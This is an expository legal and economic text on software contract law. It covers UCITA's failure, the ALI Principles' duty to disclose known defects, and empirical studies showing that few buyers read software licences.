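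Braucher expected consumer contracts to be the largest group the act covered, which is probably why the request failed. Excluding them, or the software that insurers bought, would have removed much of the reason publishers wanted the statute. In June 1998, Washington Technology reported that some of the draft's early advocates had left, and that its remaining backers in the industry thought any amendment to satisfy consumers or lenders would defeat it, because software sellers would reject the result. The carve-outs therefore reduced the number of opponents but did not address the main dispute, between software sellers and their customers.

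### The ABA and the ULC's retreat

On August 2, 2001, the ABA's Board of Governors agreed to set up a group to review the act. The group reported in January 2002. According to AFFECT's summary in the American Library Association's *MOUSS Interlibrary Loan Committee UCITA Working Group Report*, the group called the text "daunting even for knowledgeable lawyers to understand and apply" and recommended a complete redraft. The group also proposed 19 specific amendments.

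The ULC treated the criticism that UCITA was unclear as a matter of presentation. Its *Report of Subcommittee on Clarity* (2002) describes how three commissioners and Nimmer reviewed the text in five conference calls, under instructions not to change policy. Their first recommendation was to give every subsection a heading, and they noted that perhaps 75 per cent of the text came from existing uniform laws.

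Other committees offered more, proposing to let a court reject a chosen forum that was "unreasonable or unjust", as Virginia had done, and to stop mass-market licences from forbidding lawful public comment on a product's quality. The ULC adopted 38 amendments in the summer of 2002, but its committee would not change its position on the complaint that customers saw the terms too late. Kaner reports in *The UCITA Amendments* that the ABA group wanted sellers to make all their terms available before payment, for instance on a website, and that the committee thought this would impose "substantial new distribution and record-keeping costs and risks". Kaner replied that since 1975 federal law had required much the same of companies selling consumer goods with written warranties.

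By then some commissioners had lost patience, and many of them signed a petition to downgrade UCITA from a uniform law to a model act, which the ULC would not press every state to adopt. They withdrew the petition, but Insurance Journal reported in August 2002 that the ULC's president, King Burnett, had publicly conceded that the states were not widely enacting UCITA. He said the ULC would have to consider another approach if neither the ABA nor more states supported the act within a year. In September the ULC's executive body took UCITA off the list of acts that commissioners were to promote actively.

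The ULC asked the ABA's House of Delegates to approve UCITA at a meeting in Seattle in February 2003. According to an AFFECT press release, reposted by Cognito as *ABA Withdraws Consideration of UCITA* (2003), the ABA's sections on business law, intellectual property, litigation, and tort and insurance had voted to reject the resolution or postpone it indefinitely. The ABA's committee on national security also declined to support the act, because it might threaten critical infrastructure. The ALI's president told the delegates that he could not support it. The ULC withdrew the resolution before the delegates voted, so the ABA never formally rejected UCITA, although the vote would clearly have gone against it.

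The same month, a Senate committee in Oklahoma let that state's new bill die, according to Insurance Journal's *UCITA Legislation Dies in Okla; NCCUSL Withdraws Resolution Before ABA* (2003). A bill in Nevada also failed. Law Journal Newsletters' *Develoments of Note* (2003) dates the ULC's decision to July 31, 2003, and the ULC announced it in a press release the next day. The ULC dismissed the committee responsible for the act and stopped spending money on promoting it. It did not repeal or downgrade UCITA, which stayed in force in Virginia and Maryland and remained available for other legislatures to adopt.

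Burnett blamed "intense and incessant politics" by consumer groups, insurers, libraries and their allies, who he said had offered no concrete alternatives. He was right that organised opposition defeated UCITA, but the complaint about alternatives was unfair, since AFFECT alone had submitted thirty amendments in 2001.

### Which arguments counted

The charge of unfairness went well beyond the rule on late terms. David Rice, one of the ALI members on the drafting committee, wrote in December 1997 that Article 2B gave freedom of contract to whoever drafted the standard form. Most of its default rules were what that party would have written anyway, so the customer, who had no leverage, had to negotiate to change them. He thought the defaults should favor the customer, or that some rules should be mandatory. Supporters could answer that courts were already enforcing most of these forms, but that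 also weakens the case for a new statute. Stephen Chow, a ULC commissioner on the drafting committee, asked what market failure justified the act when the software industry was thriving under Article 2.

The argument that UCITA was unfair persuaded the ALI's members in 1998 and led states to pass bomb-shelter laws, but it alone did not stop the act elsewhere. The ULC approved UCITA in the same month that the attorneys general wrote to oppose it, and Maryland enacted it over the objections of its own attorney general.

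Lawyers were more receptive to the complaint that the act was badly drafted. It counted a term in a contrasting colour as conspicuous, and Braucher observed that yellow letters on a white background would qualify. An email counted as received once it reached the customer's provider, even if a spam filter then deleted it. Kaner found that his blood-sugar meter met the act's definition of a computer. The ULC corrected some of these problems in official comments, but legislatures do not enact comments. Its point that most of the text was borrowed is a weak defence, since wording that works for a sale of grain can be obscure when applied to a licence. The complaint about drafting appears in both the ALI's explanation for leaving and the ABA group's report. It was useful because people with no view on consumer protection could make it too.

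The three ALI members who left the project, Rice among them, also argued that codification was premature. They agreed that a focused effort to clarify software contract law was desirable, but thought the draft had "sacrificed the flexibility" needed to keep up with changes in technology and distribution, because the ULC was in a hurry. Scott's chapter explains that a judge can depart from an outdated precedent but must apply an outdated statute until a legislature amends it. His example is the warranty of merchantability, which suited sellers who supplied standard goods to many similar buyers. Sellers now routinely disclaim it because so many products are customised.

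Later events partly support the argument that it was too early to codify, since UCITA's weaker protection for buyers of online access, a minor gap in 1999, would now affect most businesses. But software has never stopped changing, so if codification must wait until it does, the time may never come. Waiting also has drawbacks. Looking back on the failed revision of Article 2, Henning judged that courts could cope with the old law, "albeit at great cost" to litigants and to people planning transactions. The argument for waiting influenced the ALI's drafting members, but there is little sign that it influenced any legislature.

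The copyright dispute was about what customers may do with a copy after paying for it. Federal law lets the owner of a copy lend it, resell it or give it away, and lets people quote from it. UCITA treated the customer as a licensee, and made it easier to enforce standard-form terms that took those freedoms away. Libraries feared that such terms would restrict lending, archiving and the use of donated software and electronic books. The clause that the drafters added in 1997 did not reassure them, because someone would have had to go to court over each disputed term. After the 1997 resolution, this dispute mattered mostly because it had brought librarians into the opposition. They organised early and stayed for six years, and AFFECT's president, Miriam Nisbet, was a lawyer for the American Library Association.

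State legislators were influenced most by who opposed UCITA. Sponsors in Illinois and Oklahoma held back their bills after hearing from manufacturers and insurers, and legislators in Arkansas noted how much opposition there was. Few of them had probably studied the act's definition of a computer. But large customers would probably not have fought so hard over an act that affected only households, and the ALI's withdrawal gave every opponent an easy opening argument.

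### The revision of Article 2 fails too

The effort to modernise Article 2 began before Article 2B and outlasted it. A study started in 1987 and led to a drafting committee in 1991. In May 1999 the ALI approved a full revision, but two months later the ULC's leaders withdrew it because industry strongly opposed it. A reconstituted committee was told to make only uncontroversial, technical amendments.

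Disagreement over software also blocked the revision of Article 2. Publishers now had no UCC article of their own, and they wanted to be sure that the revised Article 2 would not apply to them. The drafters tried several ways of defining the article's scope. *New Law for Smart Goods* (Braucher 2002) describes drafts that excluded software sold on its own but covered some software embedded in goods. In May 2001 the ALI approved a set of amendments. The drafting committee then tried at the last minute to change the scope provision in response to continued criticism from the software industry. On August 13 the ULC voted the amendments down by 89 to 53. According to *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* (Scott 2002), the ULC's leaders then had the revised version taken off the ALI council's agenda to avoid certain defeat. The software industry opposed any Article 2 that might cover software, but the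 ALI would not accept a clear exclusion.

The compromise was to exclude "information" from the definition of goods. The ULC agreed to this in August 2002 and the ALI in May 2003, so the result is usually known as the 2003 amendments. They left unclear whether a program is information. Courts had often treated software as goods, and Hardwick (2004) expected substantial uncertainty to remain. The official comment narrowed the exclusion to information "not associated with goods". The software inside a barcode scanner would then probably have stayed under Article 2, but the wholesaler's $6,000 stock program might not have. In that case, the buyer would have lost the implied warranties it had been able to claim by treating the program as goods.

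Neither camp was satisfied with the amendments. In *Revised UCC Articles Erect New Hurdles for E-Commerce*, Towle (2003), a lawyer who had presented trade organisations' views to the drafters for almost a decade, accused them of using the comment to take back what they had conceded in the text. Her other objections had little to do with software. The amendments would have made sellers liable for their advertising even to buyers with whom they had no contract, and would have barred sellers from recovering consequential damages from consumers. The opponents she lists include the National Association of Manufacturers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and a group whose name matches AFFECT's almost exactly.

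No state enacted the amendments in the next eight years. Manufacturers and retailers disliked the wider warranty liability, and the committee had given nobody a strong reason to spend money to get the bills passed. Henning thought the consensus behind uniform state law was weakening, because some interests were willing to pay for fights in the legislatures. The ALI withdrew the amendments in May 2011.

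The UCC's sponsors have had more success with their 2022 revision, but its rule on hybrid transactions does not settle whether software sold alone counts as goods. A court deciding that question for the wholesaler's stock program today would still look mainly to *Advent*.

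## The 2009 ALI Principles and the duty to disclose known defects

In 2004, the year after the ULC stopped promoting UCITA, the American Law Institute (ALI) began work on principles for software contracts, which judges may adopt, borrow from or ignore without any legislature's consent. Two law professors drafted them, Robert Hillman of Cornell as reporter and Maureen O'Rourke of Boston University as associate reporter. The ALI's members approved the text on May 19, 2009, and *Principles of the Law, Software Contracts* came out the next year.

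Judges know the ALI best for its Restatements, which summarise settled law. The reporters thought it too early to restate the law of software contracts, because courts disagreed and the technology kept changing. UCITA's critics had used the same facts to argue against writing any rules, and O'Rourke acknowledged in a 2007 draft that the label "Principles" did not fully answer that objection. She thought the benefits of some order outweighed the burden of adapting the rules later.

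### Mostly default rules

The Principles cover sales, licences and leases of software, and online access to it, if the customer gives something in return. They would cover the wholesaler's $6,000 stock program whether or not a judge counted it as goods. They leave out music, films and databases, and they cover a program built into a machine only if the buyer's main purpose was to get the program. The limit on built-in programs was sensible, because the reporters had taken their definition of a computer partly from UCITA and noted in the 2007 draft that this definition included antilock brakes.

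Under section 3.03(a), a seller gives an implied warranty of merchantability and may disclaim it, much as under Article 2. Hillman (2010), in *Contract Law in Context*, acknowledged that people disagree about what merchantable software is, since all software has glitches, but noted that businesses can still allocate the risk of unknown defects. Express warranties are harder to disclaim because a disclaimer fails if it would surprise a reasonable buyer. That rule would help the wholesaler hold the seller to the brochure's 50,000 items.

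Hillman lists six mandatory rules. One gives the buyer the full range of remedies if the agreed remedy fails of its essential purpose. Under UCITA, a seller could avoid that result by adding a sentence to the form. *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, the reporters' article in Communications of the ACM, describes another rule, which restricts remote shutdown. A seller may not use remote shutdown against consumers or anyone who bought generally available software on a standard form, and needs a court order to use it against other customers. The rule does not stop an online provider from refusing a login, because that does not affect the customer's own machine.

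Some vendors also objected to the shutdown rule, but Hillman and O'Rourke (2010) called section 3.05(b) probably the most controversial of the Principles among software vendors.

### Section 3.05(b) and the stock program

Under the 2009 ALI Principles, anyone who transfers software for money, or for a right to be paid, warrants that it has no "material hidden defects" that the seller knows about when handing it over. The warranty extends to everyone in the normal chain of distribution, and no contract term can exclude it.

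The duty applies only if the seller actually knew of the defect. The seller would have known if its testers had loaded 12,000 items into the stock program before release, seen it drop orders, and logged the fault. If nobody at the company had ever tried more than 5,000 items, the seller would not have known, however careless that was, and the wholesaler would have to rely on the ordinary warranties that the seller's form disclaims.

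The defect must also be hidden, meaning that no testing the buyer did or should have done would have revealed it. Hillman and O'Rourke (2009), in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, compared this to the rule in Article 2 that a buyer has no implied warranty against faults that an examination ought to have revealed. A judge might well expect a manufacturer with its own computing department to load 10,000 items during a trial, but few people would expect that of a plumbing business, so the section probably gives less protection to buyers with more resources.

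The reporters borrowed their test for materiality from the test for a material breach of contract. A defect is material if it keeps the buyer from getting substantially what it bargained for and reasonably expected. Silently losing orders is a material defect in a stock program, while printing crooked labels probably isn't. Kaner, who helped write the Principles, asked in *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* whether a rare crash is more material in a heart monitor than in a word processor. Under the reporters' definition it should be, since the buyers expect different things.

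A seller who discloses a defect is not liable for it under this section and does not have to repair it. The disclosure has to let a reasonable user understand that the defect exists and what it is, so "may lose orders above 10,000 items" would be enough. A technical entry in a public bug database might not be. Kaner tried reading the bug database for Apache, the web server software, and could not tell what many of the reports were about. After a clear warning, the wholesaler could still buy the program or look for a better one.

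### Three bugs

Suppose two customers reported lost orders in March. The seller confirmed the fault in April, left the repair for the next version, and sold the program to the wholesaler in June without mentioning it. That sale breaches the warranty. But the ALI reporters wrote that a seller is not liable if it has received reports and reasonably has not had time to investigate them. If the complaints had arrived the week before the sale, the wholesaler would probably lose. Cases between these two are harder. Kaner wondered whether a seller "knows" of a bug that its engineers cannot reproduce, and whether one customer's report is enough or it takes 5,000. He expected judges to decide these questions case by case.

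Hillman quoted an earlier article by Kaner, which said that a large proportion of the defects in mass-market software are "discovered and intentionally left unfixed by the publisher" before release. If that is right, the duty to disclose applies to a routine business decision, although most of the bugs that publishers leave in must be too small to count as material.

Suppose the seller discovers the fault in July, a month after the sale. It owes the wholesaler nothing under section 3.05(b), even if it never tells anyone. A customer who buys in August without a warning has a claim. The reporters base the duty on fair bargaining, and by July the wholesaler's bargain is already made. That reasoning is consistent, but the wholesaler loses orders for months when a short email would have prevented it.

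The cut-off date is also harder to apply to online software than to a disc. The Principles cover access agreements, but when a customer logs in every day to a program that the seller changes every week, there is no single delivery date. A judge could reasonably decide either way on whether each renewal counts as a new transfer. If it did, the seller would have to disclose the defects it had learned of since the last one.

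The third case is a bug that users can work around. The Principles exempt problems that are benign or need only "reasonable workarounds", and give as an example of a covered defect software that needs "major workarounds" and is down for long periods. If the wholesaler could have avoided the problem by splitting its catalogue into two files, the seller might argue that the defect was not material. That argument is much weaker if the seller did not tell the wholesaler about the workaround, because the wholesaler would have kept using one file and lost the $80,000 anyway. A judge would then have to decide whether a defect can count as minor because of a workaround the buyer did not know about.

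If the wholesaler wins, it might not recover the whole $80,000. Kaner thought customers could recover the losses an undisclosed defect caused. A critic, Mark Radcliffe of the law firm DLA Piper, agreed, complaining in CBS News' *Mandatory Software Warranties for Everyone* that the approach would disallow any limit on liability. But a rule against disclaiming a warranty does not necessarily prevent a seller from capping the damages for breaching it. The reporters said expressly that a seller could not limit damages for wrongful remote shutdown. Their summaries of section 3.05(b) contain no similar statement, so a seller could have argued that its liability cap still applied.

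### The claim that the rule was already law

The reporters insisted that the duty to disclose was not new. They relied on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which treats silence about a fact as equivalent to denying it when one party knows that disclosure would correct the other's mistake about a basic assumption of the deal, and when silence would breach good faith. A seller is ordinarily expected to disclose a hidden defect that would probably stop the buyer from paying the agreed price. The reporters also cited a 1986 Arizona decision and a 1998 California decision, both about house sales. Article 2's drafters had made a similar point in the official comments about sellers who know of hidden defects.

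The reporters also drew on the tort of fraudulent concealment. One commentator objected that this tort requires an intent to deceive, which section 3.05(b) does not mention. The reporters answered that intent can usually be inferred when a seller licenses software it knows is materially defective and knows the buyer cannot discover the defect. That is surely right in most cases, but the buyer is still better off not having to prove intent. The section also gives the buyer a contract claim, so the seller cannot argue that the economic loss rule bars a suit in tort.

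The ban on disclaimers rests on good faith. The reporters argued that a reasonable buyer who reads "as is" understands that the seller makes no express promises and does not warrant merchantability, but does not take the phrase to mean that the seller knows the program is largely worthless. In their words, "disclosure is the disclaimer". Hillman added the economic argument that, without a duty to disclose, buyers must search for facts the seller already has and bear the cost of the defects they miss.

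### The letters of May 2009

A committee of the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body of in-house lawyers, wrote to the ALI on May 11, shortly before the vote. Three days later, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which promotes the open-source rival to Microsoft's Windows, sent a joint letter asking the ALI to delay adoption so that developers and distributors could comment. According to Softpedia (2009), Horacio Gutierrez signed for Microsoft and Karen Copenhaver for the foundation.

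Gutierrez and Copenhaver's main complaint was that the Principles' warranty departed from existing law. In a letter quoted by a lawyer for software vendors on the blog page *Japan Fair Trade Commission Accuses Qualcomm of Anticompetitive Practices* (2009), they wrote that "no similar warranty appears in the Uniform Commercial Code", and that the UCC lets a seller disclaim every implied warranty. Both statements are close to true of the UCC's text, which addresses hidden defects only in a drafters' comment. But they leave out the law of fraud, which the UCC does not displace. The Principles' reporters replied that many decisions refuse to let a party contract out of liability for concealment.

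The letter's signatories also argued that there had been "no great failure in terms of substandard quality or unmet expectations", and that customers could already sue for misrepresentation. This is hard to reconcile with the first complaint, because if existing law already punishes a seller who conceals a serious defect, the new section requires little more of honest sellers. Hillman thought the resistance showed why the duty needed restating. That inference is a little hasty, since a company may obey a rule and still not want it written down where more customers' lawyers will read it.

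The second objection was that the section would increase litigation because "material" and "hidden" were vague. Hillman called this a complaint that business often raises against any consumer protection. He and O'Rourke replied more persuasively that judges have long applied both ideas and that a seller loses only if every element is present. Radcliffe had asked whether a customer could argue that the seller "should" have detected a serious bug. Under this section the customer could not, because negligence is not enough. The reporters' reply addresses who would win, but even a seller that had concealed nothing might have to hand over its bug reports and internal emails to prove it, which is expensive.

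The corporate counsel's committee complained about the cost of notifying every user. Hillman thought a list on the seller's website would be enough in some cases and an email in others. Both methods are cheap, but writing a notice that a customer can understand takes more work than publishing the engineers' list of defects. One programmer told Kaner that a project that assessed the consequences of every known limitation "will never ever ship".

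Others predicted that sellers would test less to avoid learning about defects. Kaner replied in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts approved* that a company that stops testing ships a worse product, and its customers soon report the bugs, at which point "the ignorance defense expires". If the company keeps testing but tells its staff not to write anything down, some of them may later be called as witnesses. This argument is persuasive for a company with a reputation to protect and many future sales, but weaker for a developer who sells one custom system and moves on.

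Kaner recognised that security holes are a harder case, because announcing one alerts attackers as well as customers. He noted evidence that attackers exploit at least some holes much more after publicity. A seller who knew of a serious hole and had no repair ready would have to announce it, suspend sales, or risk a claim. Software companies often keep a hole secret until they have a patch, and the section has no obvious exception for that.

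Open-source lawyers had their own objections. Open-source developers publish their code and let others copy and change it, usually without charge. The Linux Foundation (2009) argued that implied warranties would interfere with the licences these developers use, and that unnecessary lawsuits would undermine the sharing of technology. Kaner replied that the Principles specifically exempt open-source software from the disclosure rule. That is true of programs given away for free, but the exemption depends on whether the user paid, and companies do sell open-source programs. Kaner told the trade magazine CIO that where a commercial product contains open-source parts, judges would have to decide case by case how far the warranty covers them.

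Radcliffe pointed out the reverse problem, that a program paid for by advertising might escape the warranty even though its owner makes a good living from it. That seems an odd place to draw the line. The reporters also treated most open-source licences as contracts, while the Free Software Foundation had long held that its licences were permissions under copyright law, not contracts. A developer who had thought contract law irrelevant to his work could find the Principles alarming, even if section 3.05(b) never applied to him.

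The warranty also covers customers who buy through intermediaries and have no contract with the developer. Radcliffe worried that this would make a developer liable for a reseller's bad installation. The elements of the warranty seem to prevent that, because a fault the reseller introduces is not a defect the developer knew about when it delivered the program. But if the developer did know of a defect, the wholesaler could sue the developer directly, even if it had bought the program from a shop. This extended liability in a way that the general duty of honesty between parties to a bargain does not explain very well.

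Critics also objected to the drafting process. Computerwoche's *Microsoft, Linux join forces in software law debate* reported that the draft cost $45 to download and that only ALI members could take part in writing it. Kaner called the idea of an ambush "absurd", saying that publishers' lawyers had been involved from the start and that the warranty was in every draft he had read. The ALI's reporters had also worked with a liaison from the Business Software Alliance, the trade association behind the original proposal for a separate software article. Microsoft could hardly have been surprised by the warranty, though smaller companies and independent programmers may well have been.

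The vote went ahead five days after the joint letter, and members approved the Principles unanimously. Gutierrez (2009), in *Different Business Models, Common Concerns*, wrote that Microsoft was disappointed and would work to ensure that any application of the Principles did not harm developers.

### Special rules and interest groups

Nathan Oman, a law professor, had just published a defence of general contract law, one set of rules for nearly all agreements. He argued that it acts as "a prophylaxis against capture of the law by special interests". A trade association gains little by lobbying over a rule that also governs house sales and haircuts, and it faces more competition from other groups. The software industry has much more to gain from a rule that covers only software. Oman also thought that general rules leave people freer to experiment with new kinds of deal.

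Hillman answered him from his experience as reporter. The ALI had chosen advisers who had worked with large and small sellers, business customers, consumer groups and software foundations, and outsiders had contacted the reporters by letter, telephone and email. He believed this gave every side access without letting any of them take over. He also suggested that interest groups may have objected less often and less fiercely because the Principles were only guidance for courts. As for experimentation, most of the rules were defaults that parties could change, and the reporters had written some with online software in mind.

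UCITA's history fits Oman's theory better than Hillman's. It was specialized, binding law, and publishers, insurers and film studios spent money to shape or stop it. Hillman's second explanation for the calm around the Principles also supports Oman, because lobbyists had less reason to fight over a nonbinding text. On the other hand, Article 2 broadly covers every sale of goods, yet its revision still broke down partly over software. Section 3.05(b) is also poor evidence of capture, since the industry's largest company opposed it and lost.

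### What the courts did with it

Both camps expected the Principles to matter. Kaner wrote that they would influence court decisions across the United States, and Radcliffe feared "an enormous impact" because judges trust the ALI. Eric Goldman, a law professor and ALI member, was more doubtful. He told CIO that choosing Principles over a Restatement put the document "in a very ambiguous bucket".

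Goldman was right. Gottlieb checked the published decisions through June 2014 and found that no court had relied on the Principles, including section 3.05(b). Only one had cited them, the Indiana Supreme Court in *Conwell v. Gray Loon Outdoor Marketing Group* (2009), which mentioned in passing that they existed. No later decision citing section 3.05(b) is known, though an unpublished trial court order could easily escape notice. For comparison, American courts cited the American Law Institute's works more than 2,600 times in a single year, according to the institute's *ALI in the Courts* (2020).

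There is also no sign that a legislature enacted the warranty. Kaner had warned that if disclosure did not improve matters within ten years, states would make companies liable for serious errors, including ones they had not known about. When the ten years were up, Rustad (2019), in *A Commercial Law for Software Contracting*, asked the ALI and the ULC to try again with a new Article 2B.

Gottlieb's explanation is that judges, lawyers and many academics had never heard of the Principles. The drafts were hard to find online, and the press that had covered UCITA gave them little attention. This is plausible for the first few years but less convincing as time passes, because a lawyer whose client has lost money to a concealed bug has a strong incentive to look for legal authority, and scholars had written about the Principles at length.

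On June 8, 2009, less than three weeks after the vote, the vendors' lawyer who had quoted the joint letter published a clause for software licences in which the parties agree that the Principles will not apply and that neither side will mention them in court. The lawyer reasoned that the parties are free to ignore the Principles because they have no more legal force than a professor's article. The clause would exclude any new rules in the Principles, but it should not exclude the law of fraud. If the reporters were right that section 3.05(b) only restates that law, the clause gives a dishonest seller very little protection.

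The reporters' argument may also help explain why nobody has needed the section. Buyers who discover that a seller kept quiet about a defect can already sue. Torkin Manes' *Latent defects in software and potential liability* notes that in many American cases the hidden defect is evidence for a claim of fraudulent omission or misrepresentation rather than the main claim. If the wholesaler got hold of the seller's bug log today, its lawyer would almost certainly plead fraud, and would then have to prove intent to deceive, which section 3.05(b) does not require.

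## Whether default terms and disclosure change what software sellers do

UCITA relied on default warranties. The ALI Principles kept most of those defaults and added rules about showing buyers the terms before they pay. A default warranty changes what sellers do only if they lose something by disclaiming it, and disclosure is supposed to create that loss by letting buyers see the disclaimer.

### A $2 fix for a $5 defect

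Suppose a program costs $30 a copy to develop, sell and support. It has a defect that costs buyers an average of $5 a copy, though most lose nothing and a few lose a lot. The seller could fix the defect for $2 a copy. Assume competition keeps prices down to cost.

Under a mandatory warranty, a seller who leaves the defect in pays $5 a copy in claims and has to charge $35. A rival who fixes it can charge $32 and win the customer, so sellers fix the defect.

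Suppose sellers can disclaim the warranty, and buyers read and understand the terms. One seller leaves the defect in, disclaims the warranty, and charges $30. Another fixes the defect, gives the warranty, and charges $32. Buyers can see that the first program will cost them $35 once they count the loss from the defect, so they choose the second. They don't have to inspect the code, because a seller who gave the warranty at $32 without fixing the defect would lose $3 a copy. Sellers would offer this warranty even if the law didn't supply it.

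If buyers don't read the terms, they see only that one program costs $30 and the other $32. The seller who charges $32 because it fixed the defect loses the sale, so every seller ends up disclaiming warranties.

| Rule and buyers | Do sellers fix the defect? | Price | Buyer's average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory warranty | Yes | $32 | $32 |
| Default warranty, buyers read | Yes | $32 | $32 |
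| Default warranty, buyers don't read | No | $30 | $35 |

The mandatory warranty looks best here only because the fix is cheap. If the fix cost $7, no seller would make it under any rule. Under a mandatory warranty, sellers would have to pay $5 a copy in claims, plus perhaps $1 to handle them, and the price would rise to $36. Buyers would do better with a $30 program sold "as is". This is the main economic argument for letting sellers disclaim warranties, and it has some force because the people drafting a statute don't know which defects cost $2 to fix and which cost $7.

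A default warranty can still matter to buyers who never read the terms if disclaiming it costs the seller more than the $2 fix, but it rarely does. A publisher that pays a lawyer $5,000 for a form and sells 100,000 copies spends five cents a copy. A programmer who sells 500 copies would spend $10 a copy and might leave the default in place. But he could also copy a competitor's form for nothing, so default warranties mostly bind sellers who don't know about them.

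### Why sellers won't promise merchantability

The example assumes that sellers know what a warranty would cost them. Robert Gomulkiewicz, then a Microsoft lawyer, argued in the late 1990s that they do not, and blamed Article 2's "without objection in the trade" test. The trade press objects to every program, even the best, and a judge would struggle to find comparable programs because software changes quickly and products are often unlike one another. As a result, he argued, no seller dared to give the warranty.

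Gomulkiewicz's remedy was the promise of reasonable fitness that he and Kaner proposed to UCITA's drafters. They also wanted end users to get a promise about how the program works, and shops to get one that the packaging was adequate and the copies matched. Gomulkiewicz would have limited the end user's warranty to the program's functions, excluding its appearance and the accuracy of its content.

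Fear of an unpredictable standard explains much of why software sellers disclaim warranties, but a seller with that fear could give the warranty and limit the remedy to a refund, which would usually cap the cost at the price of the program. Sellers who both disclaim the warranty and limit the remedy probably believe that few customers would pay extra for a warranty.

Nobody is likely to find out whether they are right. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, modelled a seller who doesn't know what a default warranty costs and can learn only by giving it. Buyers value the warranty at *v*. It costs the seller a low amount *c*<sub>L</sub> with probability *p*, or otherwise a high amount *c*<sub>H</sub>. Disclaiming has its own cost, *k*. Looking only at the present, the seller should keep the warranty if

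*p* > (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *v* − *k*) / (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>).

Suppose buyers value the warranty at $5 a copy and it costs the seller either $2 or $10. If disclaiming is free, the seller should keep the warranty only if the chance of the low cost is above 62.5 per cent. At even odds the expected cost is $6, so the seller disclaims. But a seller looking further ahead might offer the warranty for a year, at an average loss of $1 a copy, to learn its true cost. Half the time the seller would find that the cost is $2 and earn $3 a copy in the second year, and otherwise it would start disclaiming. The average gain in the second year is $1.50 a copy, which is more than the $1 lost in the first.

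To test the idea, Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler tracked the licences of 264 software firms in 114 markets from 2003 to 2010. Firms that began with a term they could learn from, such as a warranty, were more likely to revise it than firms that began without one. The published version, *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, adds business contracts, and interviews with in-house lawyers support the finding. Revising a warranty can mean withdrawing it, so learning does not necessarily help buyers. But the result suggests why Gomulkiewicz's problem has lasted. An industry that disclaims merchantability collects no record of claims, so its lawyers can't tell a client what the warranty would cost.

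### A few careful readers

Defenders of standard forms argue that a minority of buyers who read the terms can protect the rest. The seller can't tell which buyers read and has to write a single form for everybody, so if enough of them read, it will offer good terms to keep their business. Economists call this the "informed minority" argument. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied it to contract terms in 1979, adapting earlier work on how shoppers who compare prices keep them low for those who don't.

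The share of buyers who must read the disclaimer to make fixing a defect worthwhile is roughly the cost of the fix divided by the profit on an unfixed copy. Suppose a seller earns $20 a copy with the defect and $18 without it, at the same price. If 1,000 people would buy the fixed version, fixing the defect earns $18,000. Leaving it in earns $20 from each person who doesn't read the disclaimer, which is more than $18,000 unless at least 100 people, or one in ten, read it and decide not to buy. In one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, it would have been enough for a third of shoppers to compare prices, and Schwartz and Wilde expected fewer people to compare terms than prices.

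In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced licence terms packaged with a database on disc. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that consumers are protected by "competition among vendors, not judicial revision of a package's contents".

Critics have mainly doubted that enough buyers read the terms. Clayton Gillette, a law professor who broadly supports enforcing standard forms, raised a different worry, that buyers who read the terms may not want the same ones as buyers who don't. A company with its own programmers might be happy to buy a cheap program "as is" and repair it. If only such companies read the terms, their preferences would not help the plumbing wholesaler.

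### How many people open the licence

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) looked for an informed minority of shoppers who read software licences. They used data from a research company that had installed software on the computers of a representative panel of American households to record every web page they opened in January 2007. The study covered visits by 45,091 of these households to the websites of 66 software companies. It counted someone as a reader if a page containing the licence stayed open for at least one second, a very generous threshold given that the average licence ran to about 2,300 words. It defined a shopper in three ways, as someone whose visit reached two pages, five pages or the checkout, and reported results for each definition.

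Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence, and the figure was the same when Bakos and colleagues (2014) extended the sample to 90 companies for the final version of the study. At that rate, the seller in the example would lose two customers, worth $40, by leaving the defect in, and would save nearly $2,000. Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for a real term, a promise of maintenance and support. They estimated that a seller would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to offer the promise, and that this would probably still be true if readers were ten to a hundred times as common.

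The few people who opened a licence were more likely to be dealing with a small company or a free program. This is sensible, because buyers can learn least from the reputations of those sellers, and it suggests that shoppers weigh the trouble of reading against what they might gain. For the $5 defect, they would be right not to read, because a 2,300-word licence takes eight or nine minutes, worth over $4 at $30 an hour, and choosing the better program saves $3.

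### The test of the ALI's disclosure rules

The ALI's reporters hoped that better disclosure would lead more customers to read the terms. Under the Principles, a company that wants to be sure a court will enforce its standard form should post it online where customers can easily find it. If it sells through its website, it should also make buyers click "I agree" next to the text. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), Marotta-Wurgler tested this on the same household panel, tracking visits by 47,399 households to 81 software retailers. Fifty-six retailers left the licence behind a link that shoppers had to find. The other 25 made buyers click to accept, but only three of them put the text in a box on the same page, as the ALI preferred. The other 22 put a link to the licence beside the "I agree" button, and the main comparison uses those 22.

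| Who counts as a shopper | Opened the licence where it was only a link on the site | Opened the licence where they had to click "I agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least two pages | 40 of 120,545 visits (0.03%) | 8 of 11,184 visits (0.07%) |
| Viewed at least five pages | 37 of 67,769 visits (0.05%) | 7 of 4,513 visits (0.16%) |
| Started to check out | 4 of 4,485 visits (0.09%) | 2 of 381 visits (0.52%) |
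| Started to check out, counting all of a household's visits that month as one | 4 of 2,786 visits (0.14%) | 3 of 205 visits (1.46%) |

Marotta-Wurgler averaged six such comparisons and found a difference of 0.36 percentage points, so the rule would produce about one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. Requiring a click at least doubled the rate of reading, but the rate was close to zero to begin with. The 0.36 figure is probably too high, because it depends heavily on the last row, where only three people opened the licence. The other five comparisons average about 0.16 points. When she controlled for the kind of company, product and shopper, the advantage vanished or became slightly negative, except at the checkout, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

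The study is a less direct test of the ALI's preferred design. At the three companies that showed the full text beside the button, everyone who reached the checkout saw it, so the only measure of reading was how long the page stayed open. The median was 65 seconds, too short for buyers to read much of the licence while also typing in details such as their name, address or card number.

Reading the terms would not help much if buyers then ignored them. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that people who opened a licence were as likely to buy the program when its terms were one-sided as when they were not. So few people opened licences that the comparison can't be very precise, but it gives no support to the idea that a few careful shoppers are punishing sellers for bad terms.

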